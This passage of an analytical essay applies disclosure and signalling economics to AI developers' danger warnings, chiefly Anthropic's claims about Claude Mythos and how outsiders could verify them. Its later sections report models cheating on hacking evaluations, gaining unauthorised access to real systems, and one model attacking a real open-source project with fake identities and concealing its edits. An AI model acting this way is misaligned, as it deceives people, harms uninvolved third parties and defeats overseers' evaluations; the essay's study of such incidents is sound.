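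A warning might even protect a company from regulation. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) shows in a model that firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules voluntarily reveal more, usually just enough to prevent the rules. If regulators leave a developer alone because it seems candid, the warning brings a benefit instead of the cost of 60. If that benefit is 20, a warning would bring the strong developer 120 and the weak one 70, so both would issue it.

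### If a developer wants regulation

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, he argues that the company is pushing for regulation with the hidden goal of sidelining its competitors. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said much the same.

In the example, any benefit a developer gets from burdening competitors reduces the 60 that regulation costs it. If that benefit is 15, regulation still costs either kind of developer 45 overall, but the weak one now gains 5 by claiming strength. Any benefit above 10 makes the claim worthless as evidence of strength.

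But the result is different if only a strong developer benefits from the rules. Rules that hold back competitors are most likely to hurt companies with worse models and less money to spend on complying. Suppose the rules are worth 80 to a strong developer because they hold back its competitors, and nothing to a weak one because it is one of those competitors. The strong developer gets 100 − 60 + 80 = 120 by claiming strength, while the weak one still loses 10, so the warning is good evidence of strength even if the motive is entirely selfish.

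If Sacks's charge is true, Anthropic therefore sacrificed little by warning people. The charge would also weaken the inference that Anthropic's models are capable if companies with weaker models would gain from the same rules. A rich company with a mediocre model might gain, because complying mostly takes lawyers and staff, and it would then have the same reason to issue a warning.

Anthropic's record on legislation does not fit the charge neatly. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the much weaker SB 53, which took effect in 2026. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes almost the opposite accusation to Sacks's, that Anthropic lobbied against strong rules while posing as a supporter of oversight. A company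 that hoped to crush its competitors with regulation would presumably have preferred the stronger bill, but Anthropic's choices are consistent with wanting rules it could easily meet.

A developer that warns of danger and then helps to keep the rules light loses less by warning, whatever its motive. If the rules cost 20, a claim of strength is worth 80 to a strong developer and 30 to a weak one. A call for regulation also costs the speaker less if the speaker expects it to fail. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending the development of the most advanced AI, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Few people thought that condition could be met soon, so the proposal was unlikely to cost Anthropic anything.

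### If each audience hears something different

Mutual discipline requires investors and regulators to hear the same statement. If a developer can tell investors that its model is extraordinary and tell regulators that it is nothing special, it no longer has to weigh the two effects together. The weak developer claims strength to investors to gain the 50 without risking the 60 from regulators, and the strong developer denies its strength to regulators. Neither audience then has a reason to believe what it hears.

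Investors and regulators can restore some credibility by telling each other what they heard. But if regulators impose the cost of 60 only when they find out what investors heard, the weak developer will stop exaggerating only if the chance that they find out is more than about 83%.

*Mikhail Samin's Shortform* alleges that Anthropic varies its message by audience. According to Samin, co-founder Jack Clark talks in public about the problem of giving AI the right goals, but the company tells government officials much the same thing about the risk to human existence as OpenAI's lobbyists do. If this one critic's allegation is accurate, Anthropic is behaving as the strong developer would in a private meeting with regulators, though officials can also read its public warnings.

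A company may not need to change its words, because different people can interpret the same warning differently. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Amodei's warnings sound like diligence to investors and business customers, while the general public mostly hears that AI companies are bringing about a dystopia. If regulators also hear diligence, they may impose a loss of less than 60, and the weak developer may find a warning worthwhile. But if the hostility of an alarmed public makes any developer that seems powerful lose another 50, the total loss rises to 110 and the strong developer stops warning too.

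### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. An American company files this form before it first sells shares to the public, and everyone can read the same statement. A week later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amended version contained new text on AI safety.

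Investors can sue if such a document misstates an important fact or leaves one out. In the example, the weak developer gains 50 by exaggerating. If exaggerating also carries a 30% chance of a lawsuit that costs 200, the expected cost is 60 and the developer expects to lose 10 overall. It therefore does better to be honest with investors, even if no regulator reads the document. Regulators who do read it benefit from that honesty, an effect called one-sided discipline.

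This protection works much better against false boasts than against inflated warnings. A company is more likely to be sued over a risk it left out than over one it didn't need to mention, so its lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risks, while its rival SpaceX's filing has 38 in more than 250 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

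One of the risks listed in the filing was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills notes that no company in modern history had gone so far in such a filing. But the warning is about what AI in general might do, so a developer with a weak model could have written it just as safely.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. These are claims about past events, and a company that invented them would be making false statements to investors, so a listener can learn more about the models from them than from the sentence about humanity.

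Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called it "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger "quite a lot" and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the language was extreme for a share offering but mild for Anthropic. In September, Amodei had warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The filing, as Ortutay quotes it, says AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", and it repeatedly moves from such harms to their effect on the business. The website The State of AI had predicted this sort of recasting of harms as reputational damage, liability and regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*,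 complained that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else.

This restraint is some evidence against the view that Anthropic uses warnings mainly to attract investors, as is the optimistic essay Amodei published in 2024, when the company was reportedly raising money. The evidence is modest, because lawyers tone down most things in a prospectus and investors had already heard the stronger warnings. Ortutay also suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

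The filing also bears on Sacks's charge. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company acknowledged that its stance might hurt its business, in a document where omitting a risk could have led to a lawsuit. But it only had to think such a backlash possible to disclose it, so the statement doesn't show whether the expected harm is large enough to deter a weak developer from taking the same stance.

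Some of the harm to a developer also has little to do with how strong its model is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump said in February he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A developer could avoid that penalty by cooperating with the Pentagon and still issue frightening warnings about its models.

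Investors in a public company can compare what it told them with its later accounts. *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) uses a model of repeated cheap talk to show that a manager will almost always tell investors the truth if he is patient enough, they judge him over a long enough period, and the accounts are useful enough for checking what he said. Accounts can show that a company exaggerated demand for its AI model. They are much less useful for checking a danger warning, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that the AI model was never dangerous or that the safeguards worked.

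## How far outsiders can check a warning

Outsiders can test some danger warnings without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. If a developer says its model finds serious flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software can check whether the flaws are real. The fourth premise of the critics' argument is that warnings prompt such checks, which should deter weak developers from issuing false ones. But this deterrent works only if outsiders can carry out the checks, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence for its warning about Claude Mythos Preview for the same reason it issued the warning.

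### When silence looks bad

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove their claims end up revealing almost everything, because buyers think badly of those who stay silent. Buyers likewise think badly of AI developers that don't publish benchmark scores.

Suppose ten developers have each used a model to look for software flaws. The weakest model found 10, the next found 20, and so on up to 100, and each developer can prove its figure at no cost. If nobody published anything, listeners would credit every developer with the average of 55. The five developers with 60 or more would therefore gain by publishing. Listeners would then credit the silent ones with an average of 30, so the developers with 40 and 50 would publish too. The developer with 30 would then publish for the same reason, followed by the one with 20. Only the developer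 with 10 has no reason to publish, and listeners can infer its figure from its silence.

This reasoning fails if some developers have a good excuse for silence. Suppose there are 20 developers: two that found 10 flaws, two that found 20, and so on up to 100. One of each pair can't publish because attackers could still use the flaws it found, and listeners don't know which developers are in that position. The ten that can't publish found 55 flaws on average, so developers with low figures benefit from staying silent too. The four that found 40 or fewer and are free to publish now keep quiet, and listeners credit every silent developer with about 46 flaws, the average for the whole silent group. A developer that found 10 therefore gets much more credit than before, and as much as one that found 100 but can't prove it.

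A warning can be harder to check than a boast because the developer can say that the evidence is too dangerous to publish. A developer that praises its model's coding has no comparable excuse for withholding the test scores.

### When saying little looks good

A strong seller may also deliberately leave out evidence of its strengths. *Uninformative Advertising as an Invitation to Search* (Mayzlin and Shin, 2011) examines why American Express ran a campaign, "My Life. My Card.", that never mentioned its excellent rewards programme. In the paper's model, a product has two features, each good or poor. The best firm has two good features, the middling firm has one and the worst firm has none. An advertisement has room for only one feature, and no firm can claim a good feature that it lacks. The best firm therefore looks like the middling firm if it names a feature, but buyers may mistake it for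 the worst firm if it names nothing.

Buyers can also do research, for example by reading reviews. Suppose a product has two features and is worth 100 to a buyer if both are good, 50 if one is, and nothing if neither is. Research costs her 2. Firms with two good features and firms with none are equally common. Both kinds advertise vaguely and charge 70, while a firm with one good feature names it and charges 50.

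| Firm | Chance that research is favourable | Expected revenue from a vague advertisement | Revenue from naming a good feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 63 | 50 |
| Middling | 50% | 35 | 50 |
| Worst | 20% | 14 | Not possible |

A buyer who sees the vague advertisement expects a value of only 50, so she won't pay 70 without research. If the research is favourable, the chance that the firm is the best one rises to about 82%, so the product is worth about 82 to her on average and she buys it. The best firm is willing to be vague because it expects the research to be favourable. The middling firm prefers a guaranteed 50, and the worst firm has nothing to name.

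Economists call it countersignalling when strong senders leave out the usual proofs that middling ones supply. Mayzlin and Shin mention an earlier model in which a job applicant decides whether to bring up his school grades when the employer will also see his letters of recommendation. They also cite a 1991 study in which mediocre firms announce good earnings news while the best and worst firms tend to conceal it.

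The pattern depends on buyers being able to investigate. Mayzlin and Shin prove that otherwise the best firm would do better to name a feature than to stay vague. The middling firm must also be fairly likely to fail buyers' checks, or it would risk being vague too.

Mayzlin and Shin wrote about consumer advertising, so any lesson for AI is an application of their model, not one of their findings. Suppose a developer says only that its model is too dangerous to release. It might have an extraordinary model and expect investigators to confirm the claim, or it might have a poor model and no results to publish. Listeners should therefore wait for the investigation before raising their opinion of the developer. If the developer keeps investigators out, listeners have no more reason to believe a vague warning than a vague boast.

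This model fits a chief executive's remark in an interview better than it fits a technical report. In the model, middling firms give details, while the best firm stays vague because a short advertisement has no room for the facts that would set it apart. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was full of details, but Anthropic could publish as many pages as it liked, so it would be unfair to compare it to a middling firm on that basis.

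### What Anthropic offered as proof

In April, Carlini and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. They described a few that maintainers had already patched, published hashes of documents about others, with the documents to follow later, and reported what human reviewers thought of a sample.

The patched flaws were the easiest to check, because anyone could compare the old and new versions of the software. But Anthropic had picked these examples, so they showed what the model could do at its best, not how often it succeeded.

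The researchers pointed out in a footnote that a hash does not show what is in a file, and that their files "could be empty". A developer with no findings could therefore publish hashes too, but outsiders would find out when the documents were due for release.

Anthropic later put its hashes in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document that names the software, describes the flaw and gives the steps for reproducing it. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and have an expert test the flaw on the old version of the software. The company says it never removes a hash, and it marks the ones it withdraws, so it can't quietly drop its failures. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.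 A sceptic therefore needs an independently saved copy of the ledger to prove when Anthropic made a commitment.

Anthropic's human reviewers had checked 198 reports by April. They agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. These figures don't give the false-positive rate, which is the share of reports that describe no real flaw. The sample also wasn't random, because Anthropic sent the reviewers the most serious reports, after another copy of the model had screened them.

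Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the missing false-positive rates. A tool that flags every line of a program will find every flaw in it, so a large number of findings is impressive only if most of them are real. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* also criticized the model's 244-page system card for having no false-positive rate, no list of flaws and no count of the previously unknown ones.

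Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this problem by concentrating on memory errors, a kind of flaw that other software can confirm automatically. They said they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. Their approach did not cover flaws that only a person can judge.

By 22 May, human reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% of the 1,752 were as serious as the model had estimated. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, and Anthropic (2026) reported that 94.2% were real flaws.

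Khlaaf's objection was fair in April and much weaker by the end of May, though some doubts remain. Anthropic hired the firms. By November they had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates on its dashboard, and they took the most serious ones first, so a smaller share of the rest may be real flaws. The 94.2% includes real flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also covers findings from several Claude models, so it is a poor measure of Mythos Preview alone.

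### What maintainers and auditors found

Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than its reviewers' verdicts. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, with no obvious reason to help an AI company by patching flaws that aren't real. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The published records include flaws in the Linux kernel, the FreeBSD operating system and OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt connections. But the dashboard tracks only open-source software, which excludes systems such as Windows, so it can't confirm Anthropic's claim to have found serious flaws in every major operating system.

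Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. To outsiders, that could mean that maintainers are overwhelmed, as Anthropic says, or that they judged many of the reports not urgent. Some maintainers did ask Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number suspicious, and wrote in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" about data that Anthropic would not release in detail. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but he cited no test.

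Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, audited the ledger twice. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten findings were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that 168 more were due to reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and exceptions, so the delays didn't necessarily violate it. But the company didn't update the ledger until late August, when all 178 findings would have been past 90 days.

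After that update, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings given by Claude and by the software's maintainers. Of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. This is the clearest sign of exaggeration in the evidence on Mythos, and outsiders could detect it only because Anthropic had published both sets of ratings. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patches while the ledger listed 202.

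He also thought it suspicious that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than maintainers had fixed. This criticism is weaker, because a withdrawal doesn't always mean a false alarm. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and publishes a new hash. But the company did have to correct its counts in November, when it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many findings turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

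The best-known verdict from a maintainer came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In a post accompanying daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he writes that Mythos examined about 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five "confirmed" security flaws. His team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real flaw of low severity. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

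One program is a small sample, as Stenberg said, and curl was a hard test. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the easy flaws were gone. Mythos also reported about 20 lesser bugs with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg's experience is good evidence that Mythos was not far better than other tools at finding flaws in well-tested code, but weak evidence that its abilities were ordinary.

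### What independent testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, could run Mythos Preview itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a "step up" from earlier ones. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

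Because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the institute declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed on a second simulated network. In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded on the first network in six of ten attempts and on the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

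The institute's April results only partly support Anthropic's claims about finding flaws, although Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) said they backed them up. The institute used exercises and simulations, while Anthropic's most striking claim was about unknown flaws in real software. CyberScoop reported in May that outside evaluations matched Anthropic's results, but it took those evaluations from Anthropic's update, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to leave out people like Stenberg.

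Stenberg and the institute disagree less than they seem to. Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills. Carlini and colleagues had said in April that models already on sale were extremely good at finding flaws. They claimed a much bigger lead for Mythos Preview in turning flaws into working attacks, and a report on curl's code would not have revealed that lead.

Two academic benchmarks later measured that second skill, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control for 21 of them, and no other model did so for any of them with the same tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks within two hours, compared with 15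 for Opus 4.6.

These tests were not fully independent, because Anthropic ran the Claude models in them and had supported the development of both benchmarks. But software graded ExploitBench, and its creators checked the results and the transcripts. The benchmark also kept one of the browser's main defences switched on. Anthropic's own Firefox test, which produced the 181 exploits in the April announcement, left out the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. The researchers noted this in a footnote.

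The tests support a narrower claim than many people heard. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building attacks, but its advantage in finding flaws was less certain, and it overrated how serious the flaws were.

It is harder to say whether the warning led to these checks. The institute had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023, and would presumably have tested this one even if Anthropic had only boasted about it. Stenberg, Schneier and Garrity were responding to the warning and the publicity around it, but none of them could use the model. Stenberg signed a contract for access but never received it. Someone else eventually ran the scan and sent him a report, so he could judge what Mythos had found but not how thorough the scan was.

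### Three later claims

Outsiders could check some claims from later in 2026 much more thoroughly than others. OpenAI had rated its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, and said the results supported that rating. Both models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

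The earlier model's failure makes this test more informative than a long list of flaws. If weaker models fail and stronger ones succeed, a pass is strong evidence of capability, and a developer with an ordinary model can't get a pass by describing its model in frightening terms. The conditions still favoured the models, because the network had no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These advantages matter a great deal when estimating how much harm the models could do, but less when comparing them with GPT-5.6 Sol, unless only the newer models had the extra access.

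The second claim, discussed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), was about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal company data. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR said the August report had understated the acceleration.

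If Anthropic used every warning as an advertisement, METR should have found that it overstated the acceleration, not that it understated it. But a risk report creates different incentives from a product launch. Rapid acceleration could trigger stricter requirements under Anthropic's own safety policy and attract regulators' attention, so a company with strong models has some reason to play it down. METR's finding shows that an outsider with access can correct a company in either direction, but not whether Anthropic was responding to these incentives or simply misjudged the pace.

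Readers could not repeat METR's work because the public version left out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed this evidence because it could help other developers go faster. That may be a sound safety reason, but the removal would also protect a commercial lead, and readers can't tell the two motives apart. Secrecy can also hide weaknesses. METR had reviewed a different part of the same risk report in October, and unpublished examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

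The public had the least evidence in the third case. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. The companies had told the US government, and The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. If the report is accurate, people who knew more than the public took the findings seriously. But a cautious agency might make the same request before it had confirmed anything.

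In cryptography, a company can sometimes demonstrate a result without explaining it. Outsiders could encrypt a message with the system and challenge the company to read it. The company might fail that test if the weakness is still theoretical, though it could perhaps attempt a deliberately simplified version of the system. It might also be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent the technique in the 1980s, responded to the news by calling for careful disclosure and opposing a slowdown in the research.

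### Evidence too dangerous to publish

The danger that makes a claim worth checking also justifies withholding the evidence, and a more alarming claim provides a better excuse for doing so. Anthropic would have been reckless to publish thousands of unpatched flaws so that readers could count them. But a company that had found only a dozen could have given the same reason for publishing none, so secrecy, even when responsible, is not evidence of a strong model.

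For software flaws, the problem shrinks with time, because a flaw is much less dangerous to describe once people have installed the patch. But this can be slow. Garrity calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at its pace so far. A customer choosing between models can't wait that long, and the model in question will be obsolete by then. Some dangers never become safe to describe. A developer that says its model can design a dangerous virus may never be able to publish the design as proof, because the human body can't be patched like software.

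A trusted examiner can get around this by publishing a verdict without the method. The UK institute published the number of steps Mythos Preview had completed, which doesn't help an attacker. In the example with 20 developers, suppose each could show its findings in confidence to a trusted examiner. Those with dangerous evidence could then prove their figures as well as anyone else, and weak developers could no longer be mistaken for them. An audience can accept that a company must keep its evidence secret from the public and still ask why it hasn't let an examiner see it.

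A warning may go untested simply because few organisations have the skill to test such models, and they can't test all of them at once. The developer also usually decides which outsiders get access, which version of the model they test, and what they may publish. A company that expects a bad result can refuse testing or choose a less demanding examiner. An outside test is most informative when the examiner has tested competitors' models in the same way and would have published a bad result too.

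### Rivals who can check for themselves

A competitor with a similar model can check a warning without anyone's permission. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, considers two AI developers that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A developer that sees the evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down. In the paper's model, a warning is most credible when the developer receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

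A rival that will have a comparable model in three months can discover an exaggerated warning then, but if the rival is five years behind, a false warning could give the sender a long head start before anyone found out.

The paper also finds that showing a rival only the most alarming evidence can make it distrust everything it sees. This favors a complete ledger, including withdrawn entries, over a few spectacular examples like those in Anthropic's April post. Another result is that both developers may wait for too high a level of danger before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. A rival's failure to react is therefore weak evidence that it disbelieves the warning.

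The paper is about persuading a competitor that a risk is real, whereas the critics' argument is about persuading customers and investors that a model is powerful. Customers and investors can still learn from what competitors do. OpenAI could judge Anthropic's claims in April better than most because it reportedly had a similar model. Its decision to restrict that model is better evidence about the danger than Altman's joke about the bomb shelter, although restricting a model can also make it look more impressive.

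A warning is easiest to believe when competitors can nearly match the model, but that is also when the developer has the smallest lead to advertise. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had improved substantially faster than the trend the UK institute had estimated. The comparison made Anthropic's claim about the growing danger more believable, but it also gave customers who wanted a model that powerful an alternative to Anthropic's.

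## Which dangers imply capability and which imply failure

A warning can pass every check and still give listeners no reason to think the model is powerful. For example, a chatbot that tells voters the wrong registration deadline is dangerous because it does its job badly. It is a counterexample to the critics' fifth premise, that danger implies capability.

A capability finding is evidence of what a model can do when it tries or is directed to, such as break into a computer. A propensity finding is evidence of what it tends to do without being told to, such as cheat on a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* separates tests of the two and says it is much harder to establish whether a model will misbehave than what it can do. A failure finding is evidence that a model does a task badly or unreliably. A model can also be dangerous because its developer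 left out a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons.

A listener can judge each kind of danger by how much more often a strong developer's model would produce it than a weak developer's model would. The figures below are invented and, like the earlier examples, start from a 30% chance that the developer is strong.

| Finding | Strong developers whose model produces it | Weak developers whose model produces it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer is strong |
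|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds unknown flaws in major software | 60% | 6% | 10 | about 81% |
| Tries to cheat on tests | 90% | 90% | 1 | 30% |
| Gets simple facts wrong | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | about 15% |
| Ran for months with a faulty filter | 10% | 10% | 1 | 30% |

Only the software flaws support the fifth premise. The factual mistakes count against it, and the cheating and the faulty filter do not change the listener's estimate. Nobody has measured these rates across developers, but several cases from 2026 suggest which guesses are reasonable.

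### Software flaws, cheating and voting dates

Finding unknown software flaws clearly shows capability, because a model can't do it through carelessness. So does taking over AISI's second simulated network, which Shah reported no model had done before the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. A buyer could infer that the model was very good at understanding and writing code. But a success rate of three in ten, which might please a security team, would be useless to a customer who needs the right result every time. The inference about capability also weakens as other models catch up, because a feat that most models can manage no longer identifies a strong developer.

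Strong and weak models seem to be about equally prone to cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used an automated monitor to look for models that broke the rules of hacking exercises or went outside their scope. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked the computer they were running on. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and more capable models didn't do so more often. AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model.

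A buyer who hears that a model cheats should therefore trust its work less but keep roughly the same estimate of its capability. That estimate might even fall, because a model that looks up the answers can score high on a skill it lacks. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it reads the transcripts by hand before publishing its own capability results, to make sure cheating has not inflated them.

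Wrong answers about voting are a danger that implies failure. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots before the November US midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

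An election office could infer from these scores that it shouldn't let Claude answer questions about deadlines, but it could infer much less about Claude's capability. Ranking developers by these scores would have put Anthropic well behind OpenAI in a year when Anthropic's models set records on hacking tests. The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, perhaps because the products look up current information differently. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used an interface meant for developers, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

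Missing safeguards can make a model more dangerous while its abilities stay the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's rating for one kind of chemical and biological risk got worse after the company disclosed a gap in its filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months. The gap is a reason to doubt Anthropic's care, but it doesn't show how much chemistry its models know. Developers sometimes leave safeguards out deliberately. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation for defensive security work, lacks the safety filters built into Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 is therefore more dangerous to hand to a stranger, even if the two models' abilities are identical.

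A chemistry filter would be pointless on a model that knew no chemistry, so a warning that the filter is missing implies some ability. But even a mediocre model may know enough chemistry to need one.

### The July 2026 test

A single incident can be evidence of both capability and propensity. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of hacking exercises on two simulated networks. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

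According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in ten of the runs a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

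Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the incident is evidence of its propensity to deceive. It is also evidence of capability, because a weak model could not have got that far.

Suppose half of strong models and half of weak ones would attempt such an attack during a hard exercise, and 60% of strong models but only 6% of weak ones could carry it as far as Mythos 5 did. Strong models would then produce an incident like this 30% of the time and weak ones 3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of ten that comes entirely from the difference in skill. But the developers of strong models may also be better at training them to behave. If only 5% of strong models would attempt the attack, they would produce an incident 3% of the time, the same as weak ones. The incident would still prove that this model could do these particular things, but it would no longer help a listener tell a strong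 developer from a weak one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how common the conduct was. They put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as the maintainer of an open-source project.

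| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave in other runs for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
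| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect score, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its restraint may partly reflect a lack of ability. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was outside its task or would do harm. It may also have behaved well because it recognised that its behaviour was being tested. The newer Claude models mentioned being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. Recognising a test takes some ability, so a low rate of misbehaviour could be a sign of a capable model.

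Attack rates rose with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. The pattern also did not continue with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which attacked about one two-hundredth as often as Mythos 5. The update is unlikely to have made the model that much less capable.

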